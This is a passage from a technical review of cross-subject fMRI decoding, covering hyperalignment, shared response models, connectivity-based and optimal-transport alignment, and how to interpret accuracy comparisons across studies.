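| New people, same clips, different make of scanner (33) | 100% | 70% | 88% |
| Still pictures (358) | 94% | 69% | 81% |
| Still pictures, reappraisal by distancing (45) | 82% | 44% | 76% |

Chance is 50% throughout, but the first row is not directly comparable with the others. In the training cohort, the decoder classified each map against a fixed threshold. In the new cohorts, it compared two maps from the same person and picked the one with the higher score, which is easier. For example, if someone's maps score 0.9 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0, the decoder puts both in the same class and gets one wrong, even if it orders the pair correctly.

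We can estimate this advantage by assuming that the scores in the two conditions follow independent bell curves of equal width. An accuracy of 83% against a threshold then corresponds to about 91% in a forced choice, and 78% to about 86%. By this estimate, the reappraisal decoder lost about three points on the 33 new people, although its reported accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The acceptance decoder lost about 16 points rather than eight.

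The reappraisal decoder still transferred well across scanners, countries and a change from film to photographs. The acceptance decoder's failure in the last row is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues take it as evidence that the decoder is specific to acceptance, since those 45 people were using a form of reappraisal. But the same decoder detected reappraisal in the 33 people who watched the film clips, so it may be a weaker decoder that also fails when the material changes.

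The researchers also tried their decoders on 33 people who regulated their response to painful heat. None of the decoders worked on whole-brain data. After the researchers removed the visual network's voxels, the reappraisal decoder reached 76%. Because they made this change after the decoders had failed, the result needs confirmation in another dataset, though weights learned from films could plausibly add noise when people have nothing to watch.

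Some decoders lose far more accuracy when the site changes. Huf, Kalcher and colleagues (2014), in *On the generalizability of resting-state fMRI machine learning classifiers*, trained classifiers to tell men from women using scans of people at rest. Sex is a trait rather than a mental state, but their public collection of 1,170 people from 27 datasets let them compare accuracy on new people from the same dataset with accuracy on people from other datasets. A classifier trained on 70 people from Beijing was right for 79% of other people in the Beijing dataset. A classifier trained on 140 people from Beijing was right for only 61% of people in the other datasets.

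A classifier trained on the ICBM dataset started much lower, at 62%, and dropped only to 60%. Age may partly explain the difference, since nearly everyone in the Beijing sample was about 21 years old, while ages in the ICBM sample varied widely. Huf and colleagues recommend training on data from several sites if the classifier will be used elsewhere.

### What a drop in accuracy leaves open

Shinkareva and colleagues found lower accuracy on new people and concluded that part of the neural representation is specific to each individual. *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories* draws the same conclusion. But these tests can't distinguish a different code from the same code in a slightly different place. In the wave example, the two people's patterns were identical but 4 mm apart, and a decoder that used the fine wave got everything wrong.

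The within-subject score doesn't show whether the code has moved or changed, since a newly trained decoder can succeed in either case. Zhang and Farivar found no correlation between how much the shape of the cortex varied across people at a given point and how much local pattern they shared there, so poor matching of the folds probably doesn't explain the differences between areas. But even where the folds line up, a functional area can lie in a different position relative to them in different people, so checking the folds isn't enough to show whether the code has moved.

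People may also have been thinking about different things. Shinkareva and colleagues let each person choose which properties of a castle to think about, and Nawa and Ando could not check what anyone was remembering. Some of the loss in both experiments could come from these differences, even if people's brains encode the same thought in the same way.

If accuracy drops because of displacement, functional alignment should restore it. In their 2011 work on hyperalignment, Haxby and colleagues compared functional alignment with a baseline of anatomical matching.

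## Hyperalignment and shared response models

*A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced hyperalignment, which rotates each person's voxel space into a space shared by the whole group. To provide data for the alignment, 21 people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner. Ten of them, at Princeton, also saw still pictures of faces (of men, women, monkeys and dogs), houses, chairs and shoes. The other 11, at Dartmouth, saw pictures of two insect species, two bird species and two primate species.

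### Rotating 21 brains into one space

The researchers took 1,000 voxels per person from ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. They chose voxels whose signals during the film correlated well between people, and they analyzed the 500 in each hemisphere separately. Scanning during the film produced 2,205 brain images per person, one every three seconds. Everyone saw the same scene at the same moment, so the patterns from each moment can be matched across people.

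The Procrustes solution directly gives the best rotation between two people's data. To align all 21 people, the method first builds a common target in passes. The first pass starts with an arbitrary person as the reference, rotates a second person's patterns onto it and averages the two at every time point. This average becomes the reference for the third person, and so on through the group. The second pass rotates each person's data to the reference left by the first pass and averages all 21. The last pass computes each person's final rotation to that average.

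The second pass matters because it gives everyone equal weight, which the first pass does not. The paper's methods section describes each new reference in the first pass as the average of the old reference and the new person's data. Taken literally, this gives the last person half the weight and the first person about a millionth.

In symbols, let Bᵢ be person i's table of film responses, with a row per time point and a column per voxel, and Rᵢ that person's rotation. Hyperalignment looks for rotations that minimize

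Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖², where M = (1/N) Σᵢ BᵢRᵢ

The average M and the rotations depend on each other, so the method has to alternate between estimating them. Each dimension of the resulting common space is a weighted mixture of voxels rather than a single voxel. The weights differ between brains, but the mixture's time course over the film is similar.

Finally, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the group's average response varies most, and kept 35 of the 1,000 dimensions. Accuracy kept rising beyond 20 dimensions, but was about the same with 35 as with all 1,000. According to the 2020 review by Haxby and colleagues, these 35 account for 58% of the variance in responses to the film, while the contrast between faces and objects accounts for only 7%. Aligning only the face region would therefore leave most of the response unaligned.

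### Accuracy on film scenes, faces and animals

The researchers learned the rotations from one half of the film and tested the alignment on scenes from the other half. They correlated 18 seconds of one person's responses with the other viewers' average response to the same 18 seconds and to more than 1,000 other segments. They counted an answer as correct only if the right segment had the highest correlation. Nobody saw a scene twice, so the researchers couldn't train a decoder on a person's own responses to it.

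For the still pictures, they learned the rotations from the whole film, so alignment required no labelled pictures from a new person. They trained a classifier on everyone but one person and tested it on that person's data from a run also left out of training.

| Test | Guessing | Own decoder | Others' decoder, anatomical alignment | Others' decoder, hyperalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments (21 people) | under 1% | – | 32.0% | 70.6% |
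| Seven face and object categories (10) | 14.3% | 63.2% | 44.6% | 63.9% |
| Six animal species (11) | 16.7% | 68.9% | 37.4% | 68.0% |

With anatomical alignment, decoders trained on other people's data kept only part of the margin over chance that decoders trained on the person's own data achieved: 62% for faces and objects, and 40% for animals. This fits the earlier pattern, since the faces and objects task includes broad distinctions, such as face or house, while the animal task has only finer ones. Hyperalignment recovered essentially all of the loss in both tasks.

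However, equal accuracy doesn't show that the brains are interchangeable, because the decoders trained on other people had nine or ten times as much training data. For faces and objects, they learned from 441 patterns, compared with 49 for a person's own decoder, and for animals from 540, compared with 54. The extra data could have made up for real differences between people. Haxby and colleagues acknowledge that more data would also improve the individual decoders, and that it would take further work to find out how much is peculiar to each brain.

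The results show that most of the loss under anatomical alignment came from a mismatch that a rotation can correct, at least in this region and for these distinctions. The mismatch may be more than a shift in position. In 2010 the same group tried stretching the cortex like a rubber sheet until people's responses to a film matched, which moves patterns around but keeps neighbors next to each other. Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby (2018), in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome*, state that such warping does not align the fine patterns well enough to identify film segments. Hyperalignment can recombine voxels freely, which is apparently necessary to align these patterns.

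### Rotations learned from still pictures

The 2011 experiment also tested the effect of narrow alignment data. The researchers relearned the rotations from responses to still pictures and applied them to both the pictures and the film.

| Alignment data | Film segments, Princeton | Film segments, Dartmouth | Faces and objects | Animal species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 65.8% | 74.9% | 63.9% | 68.0% |
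| Pictures of faces and objects | 17.6% | – | 62.9% | – |
| Pictures of animals | – | 28.3% | – | 76.2% |

Rotations learned from pictures worked well on held-out runs of the same pictures but badly on the film. Across the 21 people, average accuracy at identifying film segments was about 23% with these rotations, compared with 32% with anatomical alignment alone. Functional alignment based on such narrow data therefore transferred to the film worse than no functional alignment.

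The algebra of the two-voxel example suggests why. The average responses to seven categories can vary along at most seven directions, but each rotation has to align all 500 dimensions of a hemisphere. In the remaining directions, the rotation is determined mostly by noise and may scramble patterns that anatomy had roughly lined up. A decoder for the same seven categories would not reveal this, because it uses only the directions along which the responses to those categories vary.

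Choosing too few dimensions causes a similar problem even when the rotations are good. In the space learned from the film, the researchers found the components that best captured responses to faces and objects. Twelve of these components gave 67.7% accuracy on those categories, slightly more than the full space, but components chosen this way reached only 55.0% on animals and 50.1% on film segments.

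Decoding animal species across people was more accurate when their responses were aligned using the animal pictures (76.2%) than when they were aligned using the film (68.0%). Haxby and colleagues suggest that the pictures sampled the relevant part of the space more thoroughly. Aligning with such pictures is useful if a researcher knows in advance what a decoder must distinguish. But each new person then has to view those same categories while the researcher records which one is on the screen. This produces labelled examples that could be used to train a decoder for that person alone, so the 76.2% is weaker evidence of transfer than the 68.0%.

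It isn't clear how much of the film's advantage on film segments comes from its variety, because there was also more of it and it evoked stronger brain responses. With chance at 14% in both cases, the researchers could identify 74.5% of single brain images recorded during the film and 32.5% of those recorded during still pictures.

The alignment still worked when the film left out the animals that the decoder later had to recognize. The researchers cut every moment with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, plus the 30 seconds after it, and recomputed the 35-dimensional space. Accuracy went from 64.8% to 65.0% for faces and objects and from 67.6% to 67.1% for animals. As the algebra implies, other stimuli can supply the variation that the alignment needs. The film still showed people, though, and nobody tested whether an alignment made without human faces would work for decoding them.

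Good alignment also takes a lot of film, as decoding accuracy between people peaked only when about 85 minutes of it were used. By the timings in the paper, the whole experiment on faces and objects took under an hour of scanning, so collecting labelled data from a new person would be faster if only that one decoder were needed. Hyperalignment saves time only when the same rotation can be used for many decoders.

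Hyperalignment has a less impressive record outside the visual system. Al-Wasity and colleagues aligned people's motor areas using their responses as they watched 25 blended actions and imagined doing them. They then used other people's data to decode which of three actions someone was imagining. The highest accuracy in any small region was 47.5% after hyperalignment and 38.75% after anatomical alignment, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because each figure is the best of many regions, both probably overstate how accurate a decoder would be in a region chosen beforehand.

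### Covering the whole cortex

*A Model of Representational Spaces in Human Cortex* (Guntupalli, Hanke and colleagues, 2016) extended hyperalignment to the whole cortex by combining many rotations, each covering a small area. A single rotation for the whole cortex could have combined visual and motor voxels into one dimension because their activity happened to rise and fall together during the film.

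*Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* (Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps of searchlight hyperalignment. Software first matches the brains by their folds. It then centers a disc with a 20 mm radius, called a searchlight, on each of 40,962 points per hemisphere. For each disc, it runs hyperalignment on only the points inside, 610 on average. Finally, it adds the overlapping rotations into one large matrix per hemisphere. An entry in this matrix is zero if its two points never share a disc, so a point can receive signal only from its own neighborhood.

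A disc with a larger radius can correct bigger differences between brains but is less precise about location. In 2020 Haxby and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically worked out the best size. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* used a radius of 10 mm, partly to save computation and partly because larger discs had brought little improvement.

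A sum of rotations is generally not a rotation, so the large matrix can change the distances between patterns. It makes these distances more alike across people. The 2020 review reports that the correlation between two people's local pattern distances rose by 46 to 75% for films. A rotation within a fixed patch would have left those distances unchanged, so the gain comes from moving signal across the edge of the patch, for example when one person's counterpart to a region lies a centimetre further forward. This complicates the earlier test, in which different distances suggest a different code. If a researcher compares patches matched by anatomy, the distances may differ only because the patches don't cover the same functional region.

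The transpose of a person's matrix can also map the group's data back into that person's brain. Van Uden and colleagues did this for 18 people who watched 63 minutes of a nature documentary. They mapped 17 people's responses into the brain of the 18th, averaged them and trained a model to predict the response at each point of cortex from words describing the scene. It generally predicted the 18th person's responses better than a model trained on that person's own data. As in the 2011 study, this compared one person's data with the pooled data of many.

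### Aligning by connections instead of responses

The methods so far require people to see the same stimulus at the same time. Connectivity hyperalignment avoids this by changing the rows of the data table. Each row holds the correlations between one target region elsewhere in the brain and each voxel in a disc, instead of the voxels' responses at one moment. The Procrustes steps are the same as before.

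The rows still have to correspond between people, and the method uses anatomy to match them. Guntupalli and colleagues spread 1,284 target regions evenly over the cortex and treated regions at the same anatomical location in different people as the same target. Each region has a radius of 13 mm, so small misplacements should matter fairly little.

They compared the methods in 11 people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The figures below are averages over many regions of the cortex.

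| Alignment | 15-second film segments identified | Correlation between people of pattern distances | Correlation between people of connectivity profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 1.0% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Hyperalignment by responses | 13.7% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Hyperalignment by connectivity | 10.4% | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The accuracies are far lower than the 70.6% in the 2011 study because each decoder used only a small disc of cortex, often outside the visual areas. Chance was below 0.1%. Each kind of alignment works best on the kind of data it was fitted to, but it also gives most of the benefit on the other kind. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* uses a hybrid in its experiment on observed actions, fitted to both kinds of data at once, with about an hour of the same film as alignment data.

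Noise filtering explains only a small part of this improvement. The method gives noisy points small weights when it adds up its rotations, and removing noise would raise correlations by itself. To measure this effect, Guntupalli and colleagues filtered the data in the same way but kept the brains aligned by anatomy. The correlation between connectivity profiles rose from 0.15 to 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the full method.

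They also measured how local the shared structure is. After anatomical alignment, one person's connectivity profile at a given point correlated with other people's profiles at the same point only 0.005 more than with their profiles 3 mm away. After connectivity hyperalignment, the difference was 0.21. People therefore share detail at the scale of single voxels, and anatomical alignment blurs it. A low correlation between anatomically matched patches, like the one Zhang and Farivar found, is weak evidence that two people lack a common fine pattern.

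Since connectivity hyperalignment needs no common stimulus, researchers can apply it to people resting in the scanner. With under 15 minutes of such data from each of 20 people, it raised the correlation between people's connectivity profiles from 0.35 to 0.66. The gain was smaller for maps of activity during tasks such as gambling or listening to language, where the correlation between people rose from 0.58 to 0.65. According to the 2020 review, nobody had yet established whether a shared space learned from resting data is valid for a wide range of stimuli and mental processes.

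### The shared response model

Hyperalignment keeps as many dimensions as there are voxels and reduces them afterwards, if at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, build the reduction into the fitting. Their tables have the opposite layout from those above, with a row for each of v voxels and a column for each of d time points. The shared response model (SRM) writes person i's table as

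Xᵢ = WᵢS + Eᵢ, with WᵢᵀWᵢ = I

Each of the k rows of S is the time course of one feature that everyone shares, and k is much smaller than v. The matching column of Wᵢ is that feature's pattern over person i's voxels. Eᵢ is what remains. The condition WᵢᵀWᵢ = I means that the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles. With 500 voxels, a full rotation has 124,750 free parameters, while Wᵢ with 50 features has 23,725, so the SRM can fit much less noise.

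Fitting the model means minimizing the total error, Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − WᵢS‖². Because of the condition on Wᵢ, each person's term expands to

‖Xᵢ − WᵢS‖² = ‖Xᵢ‖² − 2 tr(SᵀWᵢᵀXᵢ) + ‖S‖²

There is no formula for all the unknowns at once, but each half of the problem is easy. If the patterns Wᵢ are fixed, setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

S = (1/m) Σᵢ WᵢᵀXᵢ

for m people. In words, project each person's data onto their own patterns and average. If S is fixed, only the middle term depends on Wᵢ, which leaves a Procrustes problem for each person. Its solution is Wᵢ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵢSᵀ. The algorithm starts from some initial patterns and alternates between the two steps. Neither step can increase the error, though the result may be only a local minimum.

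An alternative to the SRM's objective is to compare people in the small space by minimizing Σᵢ ‖WᵢᵀXᵢ − S‖². When k equals v, this gives the same answer, and Chen and colleagues identify it as the problem that hyperalignment solves. When k is smaller than v, a useless solution can minimize the alternative objective. Suppose that k is 1 and everyone has one dead voxel whose signal is always zero. If every Wᵢ selects that voxel, the projections and S are all zero, so the error is zero even though the projections contain no information about the responses. The SRM's objective rules this out because it requires reconstructing the full data. In an experiment on classifying pictures, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the fit to the alternative objective improved.

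The version they recommend is probabilistic. It treats the shared response sₜ at time t as a random draw and each person's brain image as a noisy copy of it:

sₜ ~ N(0, Σₛ)

xᵢₜ given sₜ ~ N(Wᵢsₜ + μᵢ, ρᵢ²I)

Here N(mean, covariance) is a normal distribution, μᵢ is person i's average image and ρᵢ² is the variance of that person's noise, which the model takes to be equal and independent across voxels. The fitting again alternates, this time between estimating sₜ and updating the other quantities. Σₛ can be diagonal without loss of generality, with entries σⱼ². If yᵢⱼ is the value of feature j that person i's image gives by itself, the estimate for that feature simplifies to

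(Σᵢ yᵢⱼ/ρᵢ²) / (1/σⱼ² + Σᵢ 1/ρᵢ²)

The simple version weights everyone equally, while the probabilistic version gives less weight to people with noisy data, so that someone with four times the noise variance counts a quarter as much. It also pulls the estimate of S towards zero when the evidence is weak. These adjustments make sense because each moment of S is estimated from one image per person, perhaps 20 in all, while each Wᵢ is estimated from thousands of images. The update for Wᵢ is still a Procrustes step. Chen and colleagues report that the probabilistic version did best in their tests, followed by the simple version and then the other methods.

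### Adding a person and comparing two models

To add a new person j, a researcher records their responses to the same film, keeps S fixed and chooses Wⱼ to minimize ‖Xⱼ − WⱼS‖² in a single Procrustes step, which changes nothing for the people already in the model. Any later recording Xⱼ′ from the same voxels can then be converted to WⱼᵀXⱼ′, and a decoder trained on the others' features can be applied to it directly. This assumes that the patterns learned from the film also hold for the new material, which, as Chen and colleagues note, usually requires a rich stimulus.

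Two separately fitted models don't share their features, even if both fit perfectly. For any orthogonal k × k matrix Q,

(WᵢQᵀ)(QS) = WᵢS

so replacing S with QS and every Wᵢ with WᵢQᵀ gives exactly the same fit. Feature 7 in one laboratory's model therefore has no particular relation to feature 7 in another's, and a decoder moved from one model to the other would produce nonsense. The remedy is another Procrustes problem, this time between the two shared responses S₁ and S₂. It can be solved only if both groups saw the same stimulus, because otherwise their columns don't correspond. Hyperalignment has the same ambiguity, since its axes depend on who served as the first reference.

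Chen and colleagues tested this with 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock*. They split the people into two groups and used one half of the episode to fit a model to each group. They then registered the two models with Q and compared the groups' average responses to the other half. With 50 features, these responses correlated a third more strongly than they did after anatomical alignment and 6 mm of smoothing.

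This supports the claim that two models differ mainly by a rotation, but it doesn't show that the features are useful. One reviewer in *NeurIPS's reviews of A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* objected that correlations rise almost automatically when smoothing or a small k shrinks the space. Chen and colleagues agreed, and replied that they used classification tests to check whether the features captured truly shared information.

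### Tests on people left out of the fitting

In the 2011 study, the group average included film responses from the person on whom the decoder was tested, though not that person's test data. Chen and colleagues removed this weakness by learning S without the test person and adding that person afterwards.

They first repeated the test with 18-second segments on three sets of recordings, each from a different part of the brain: one for *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, one for *Sherlock* and one for an audio version of *Forrest Gump*. The SRM identified more segments than anatomical alignment, hyperalignment and two standard methods of reducing dimensions. Then they used *Raiders* to align the ten people who had also seen pictures of faces and objects, and decoded the pictures. Decoders trained on other people were slightly more accurate than decoders trained on the person's own data, but they again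 had more training data.

These results show that alignment works for someone who had no influence on the common space, such as a new patient or volunteer. They are weaker evidence that the SRM is the best method, because its inventors ran the comparison and another reviewer complained that they had left out existing methods closely related to their own.

### What alignment throws away

The SRM puts everything the group doesn't share into Eᵢ. Whether this matters depends on what the decoder is supposed to read, as the same paper shows in an experiment with a spoken story.

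Forty people listened to a 15-minute story with two possible interpretations. Beforehand, half had received information favoring one interpretation, and the other half had received information favoring the other. Questionnaires showed that the two groups understood the story equally well but interpreted it differently. The researchers tried to predict each person's group from activity in the default mode network, a set of regions that includes parts of the medial and parietal cortex.

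They fitted an SRM with ten features to all 40 people, mapped the shared response back into each person's voxels and subtracted it. Then they fitted a separate SRM with 100 features to what remained in each group, leaving out one person per group for testing. They kept only the part of the training data that members of the same group shared, which removed what was specific to each individual. The table shows how well a classifier did with different parts of the data. For the second and third rows, the model of all 40 people had three features instead of ten.

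| Data used by the classifier | Accuracy (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Original data | 0.72 |
| Only the response shared by everyone | 0.54 |
| Original data without the response shared by everyone | 0.70 |
| Only the response shared within each group, with nothing removed first | 0.72 |
| The response shared within each group, after removing the response shared by everyone | 0.82 |

Removing both components helped, but removing either one alone didn't. The improvement is modest, at about four more correct answers out of 40 if each person counts once, and the standard errors are 0.04 to 0.06. The researchers also tuned the numbers of features, which may have slightly inflated the best result.

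The 0.54 matters more for transfer. An SRM fitted to everyone keeps what all listeners have in common, and in this experiment that part carried almost no information about how a person understood the story. A decoder of interpretation trained on the shared features after the usual alignment would have been using the wrong part of the data. The same features could still have been excellent for identifying which moment of the story a person was hearing.

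A pure rotation can be reversed, so it discards no information. Differences between people also survive hyperalignment over the whole cortex. Haxby and colleagues report that they become smaller after alignment but more consistent across sets of recordings, in 82% of the searchlights examined. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* tests whether these differences are related to anything outside the scanner. When brains were matched by their surfaces, fine patterns of connectivity during tasks explained 17.6% of the variance in general intelligence, compared with about 27% after hyperalignment. For connectivity at rest, the figure rose from 11.1% to about 20%. Matching brains more closely made it easier to see how people differ, presumably because variation in layout had been obscuring differences in content.

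Even a reversible alignment can hide a real difference between people by treating it as a difference in layout. Suppose two people react in opposite ways throughout a film, so that whenever a pattern grows stronger in one, it grows weaker in the other. A reflection matches their data perfectly, and so does an SRM with the sign of one column of Wᵢ reversed. A decoder trained on the first person would then attribute the first person's reaction to the second. All these alignment methods assume that people who receive the same stimulus at the same moment are in corresponding mental states. This assumption is fairly safe when people see a face or a house, but the two groups of listeners interpreted the same words differently.

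## Comparisons of alignment methods and decoders trained on many people

Most of the evidence for hyperalignment and the SRM comes from the groups that invented them. In *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding*, Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues (2021) compared five methods on four public datasets. They learned each alignment from one task and decoded another, so a method couldn't do well just by matching the few patterns the decoder needed. By their estimate, the best methods recover about half of the signal that anatomical alignment loses. For example, if people's own decoders scored 80% and other people's decoders scored 60% after anatomical alignment, a good functional alignment would raise the 60% to about 70%.

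Hyperalignment closed the whole gap in 2011, but on an easier test. That test covered one region, used voxels the researchers had picked because they responded similarly across people, and had nearly two hours of film for the alignment. For an ordinary dataset, half the gap is probably a better estimate.

Two of the five methods were Procrustes rotations, one applied within separate parcels of cortex and the other within overlapping discs, as in searchlight hyperalignment. The others were the SRM, optimal transport and intra-subject alignment, which learns how one person's responses to different tasks are related and applies that relation to other people. The SRM and optimal transport did best, and their order depended on whether the decoder used one region or the whole brain. Several of the people who ran this comparison had proposed a form of optimal transport alignment in 2019, so it isn't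 wholly disinterested either.

### How optimal transport matches two brains

Optimal transport began as the problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least work. To apply it to brains, researchers represent each cortex as a mesh of points, called vertices, and list each vertex's responses to the stimuli that both people received. The cost of pairing vertex i in the first brain with vertex j in the second is the squared difference between their two lists:

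Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Fₖᵢ − Gₖⱼ)²

Here Fₖᵢ is the response of vertex i to stimulus k in the first brain, and Gₖⱼ is the response of vertex j in the second. Each of the n vertices in the first brain starts with 1/n of the earth, and each of the m vertices in the second must end up with 1/m. A plan P states how much goes from each i to each j. The computer looks for the plan that minimizes

Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ(log Pᵢⱼ − 1)

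The first term is the total cost. The second favors plans that spread each vertex's earth over several destinations, which makes the problem much faster to solve but blurs the result, and a larger ε blurs it more. To transfer a new brain image, the software gives each vertex in the second brain a weighted average of the signals from the vertices whose earth was moved to it.

Suppose two brains each have two voxels, with the roles swapped between brains, so that voxel 1 in the first brain and voxel 2 in the second respond only to faces. With no blur, the optimal plan undoes the swap by sending each voxel's earth to the voxel with the same role in the other brain, at a transport cost of zero.

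But the weights in such an average are never negative, so a transport plan can't turn a fall in signal into a rise. In the earlier two-voxel example, a house lowered the signal in B's first voxel but raised it in A's second. No transport plan puts B's face and B's house on opposite sides of A's boundary, so A's decoder still scores 50%, whereas a rotation lets it classify both correctly. The restriction also helps, because a method that can only move and average signals has fewer ways to fit noise.

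### Keeping the matches near each other

An alignment based on responses alone could match a visual vertex in one person to a frontal vertex in another whose signal happened to be similar. Aligning each parcel separately prevents this, but it also rules out matches across the parcels' artificial borders. Two newer methods align the whole cortex at once and penalize anatomically implausible matches.

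The older of the two, Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein (FUGW), dates from 2022. It penalizes plans that distort distances, so vertices that are close together in one brain should be matched to vertices that are close together in the other. The computation is slow because it compares every pair of vertices in one brain with every pair in the other. The analyst also has three settings to tune.

Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026), in *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, propose a simpler method called SpectralOT. It describes each vertex's position by three numbers, the heights at that vertex of three smooth waves over the cortical surface. (Mathematically, these are the first three eigenmodes of the Laplace-Beltrami operator, which resemble the ways in which a drum skin can vibrate.) The waves run roughly from front to back, from top to bottom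 and from side to side. The squared difference between two vertices' positions gives a geometric cost, and the method mixes it with the cost based on responses:

C = (1 − α)C_func + αC_geom

The software first divides each cost matrix by its largest value. The setting α ranges from 0, which uses only the responses, to 1, which uses only the anatomy. Because C is an ordinary cost matrix, the software needs to solve the transport problem only once. On the same graphics card, SpectralOT took 34 seconds to align a pair of brains and transfer the test data, while FUGW took 17 minutes.

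### Why a higher correlation may mean little

In their first test, Barbarant and colleagues aligned pairs of people on 40 maps of brain activity from one set of tasks. They then used the alignment to transfer one person's maps from a different set of tasks to the other person, and correlated the transferred maps with that person's actual maps. SpectralOT beat anatomical alignment at every value of α, including 1, where the plan contains no information about anyone's responses. FUGW also beat anatomical alignment at α = 1. The researchers attribute this to the blur.

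A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the response that two people share at each voxel has a variance of 1, and each person's noise has a variance of 9. The correlation between the two people is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Now average the first person's signal over eight neighboring voxels with independent noise. If the shared response is broad enough to survive the averaging, the first person's noise variance falls to 9/8 and the correlation rises to

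1/√((1 + 9/8)(1 + 9)) ≈ 0.22

It has more than doubled, although the two brains match no better than before. A linear decoder benefits much less from blur, because its weights can already average over many voxels. Blur can also lower accuracy by merging the patterns that a decoder must tell apart. Decoding is therefore the stricter test, though blur can still affect it.

### Decoding with SpectralOT

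Barbarant and colleagues tested decoding with three people who had each viewed many pictures of objects. The researchers trained a classifier on one person's responses to distinguish 27 object categories, then gave it another person's aligned responses. If the categories were equally common, guessing would be right 3.7% of the time.

| Alignment | Average accuracy | Pairs of people (out of six) better than with anatomical alignment |
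|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 12.1% | – |
| FUGW | 10.8% | 2 |
| ProMises | 7.5% | 0 |
| SpectralOT | 14.0% | 5 |

The gain from SpectralOT is about two points, and the six pairs come from only three people, so the gain could easily be smaller or larger in other people. The comparison with FUGW may also be unfair, because the researchers set α to 0.5 for every method, but FUGW did best at higher values in their correlation test.

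They ran a larger test on 13 people and a language task, without ProMises. Both transport methods significantly outperformed anatomical alignment but did not differ significantly from each other, so SpectralOT's clearest advantage over FUGW is its speed. The alignment data in this test came from the same task as the decoding data, which is less demanding than the setup Bazeille and colleagues used.

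### Why ProMises fell below anatomical alignment

ProMises, a method by Andreella and Finos, makes the Procrustes solution unique by adding anatomical information. They reported that it improved decoding between people, but it performed poorly here. Barbarant and colleagues attribute the poor results to the efficient version of the method, which avoids decomposing a matrix with a row and a column for every vertex.

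That version first writes each person's alignment data in compressed form. If there are p paired stimuli, each person's responses span at most p directions, and the software finds the best rotation between these two small spaces. The complete map is

R = VₛQVₜᵀ

where the p columns of Vₛ are the directions in the source brain, those of Vₜ are the directions in the target brain, and Q is the small rotation. Any new pattern must first pass through Vₛ, which discards everything outside the span of the alignment data. With 40 alignment maps, the transferred pattern is always a mixture of 40 fixed patterns, however many thousands of vertices the brain has.

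In the two-voxel example, the compressed map can erase the difference between a face and a house. Suppose the only paired stimulus produced (−1, 1) in B and (1, 1) in A. The map keeps only the part of B's response that lies along (−1, 1). B's face (0, 1) and B's house (−1, 0) have equal parts along that direction, so both become (0.5, 0.5), which is on A's boundary. An ordinary rotation that fits the same pair might put the face on the wrong side of that boundary, but it would keep the face and the house apart.

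Setting α to 1 doesn't help, because the software compresses the anatomical information in the same way. Anatomical alignment itself avoids this compression by passing each vertex's signal straight to the matching vertex, which is how it can outperform a method that uses more information. The problem should shrink with more alignment data, so these results don't show that ProMises would do poorly with a long film or in its full version, which uses a larger matrix.

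### A comparison on spoken words

The benefit appears much larger in a short conference paper, *Functional Inter-Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment on fMRI Data* (Michalke and Rieger, 2025), which used fMRI recordings of 30 people listening to the soundtrack of *Forrest Gump*. Michalke and Rieger trained classifiers on 29 people to tell function words, such as articles and conjunctions, from content words, such as nouns and verbs, then tested them on the person left out. The classifiers scored 0.508 after anatomical alignment, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.611 after hyperalignment. Two other functional methods, group independent component analysis and multiset canonical correlation analysis, reached 0.637 and 0.638.

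The anatomical baseline was probably too weak. Before any alignment, Michalke and Rieger reduced each person's 117,784 voxels to 800 principal components, and they trained the anatomical classifiers on these components. If they computed the components separately for each person, as their description suggests, then component 7 in one person does not correspond to component 7 in another. Matching the brains by anatomy would then not have changed the classifier's inputs, and a score near chance would be expected.

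The functional scores could also be too high. The alignment and the test used the same soundtrack, and the paper does not describe splitting it into separate parts. If the alignment data included the test moments, the fitting could have moved the left-out person's responses at each moment closer to the group's responses at that moment, which the classifier had been trained on with their labels. The result fits the general finding that functional alignment helps, but the gap of more than ten points is not a good estimate of how much it helps.

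### Decoding pictures from one hour of data

Since about 2022, many researchers have trained decoders to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. Most use the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people viewed up to 10,000 photographs each over 30 to 40 hours in the scanner. Only 1,000 of the photographs were the same for everyone, and researchers normally reserve those for testing. This leaves no shared pictures for standard alignment methods, so these decoders align people in other ways.

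*MindEye2* (Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a separate linear layer that converts 13,000 to 18,000 voxels into 4,096 shared features. The rest of the decoder is the same for everyone and predicts the numbers that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, computes for the photograph the person saw. An image generator then turns these numbers into a picture. People don't have to see the same photographs, because CLIP's numbers provide a common target.

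The researchers train the decoder on seven people, then adapt it to an eighth with one hour of recordings, during which that person sees 750 pictures. The result shows that other people's recordings reduce the amount of labelled data a new person must provide. The decoder doesn't transfer in the strict sense, because the adaptation may change all 2.2 billion parameters and uses the known pictures as labels.

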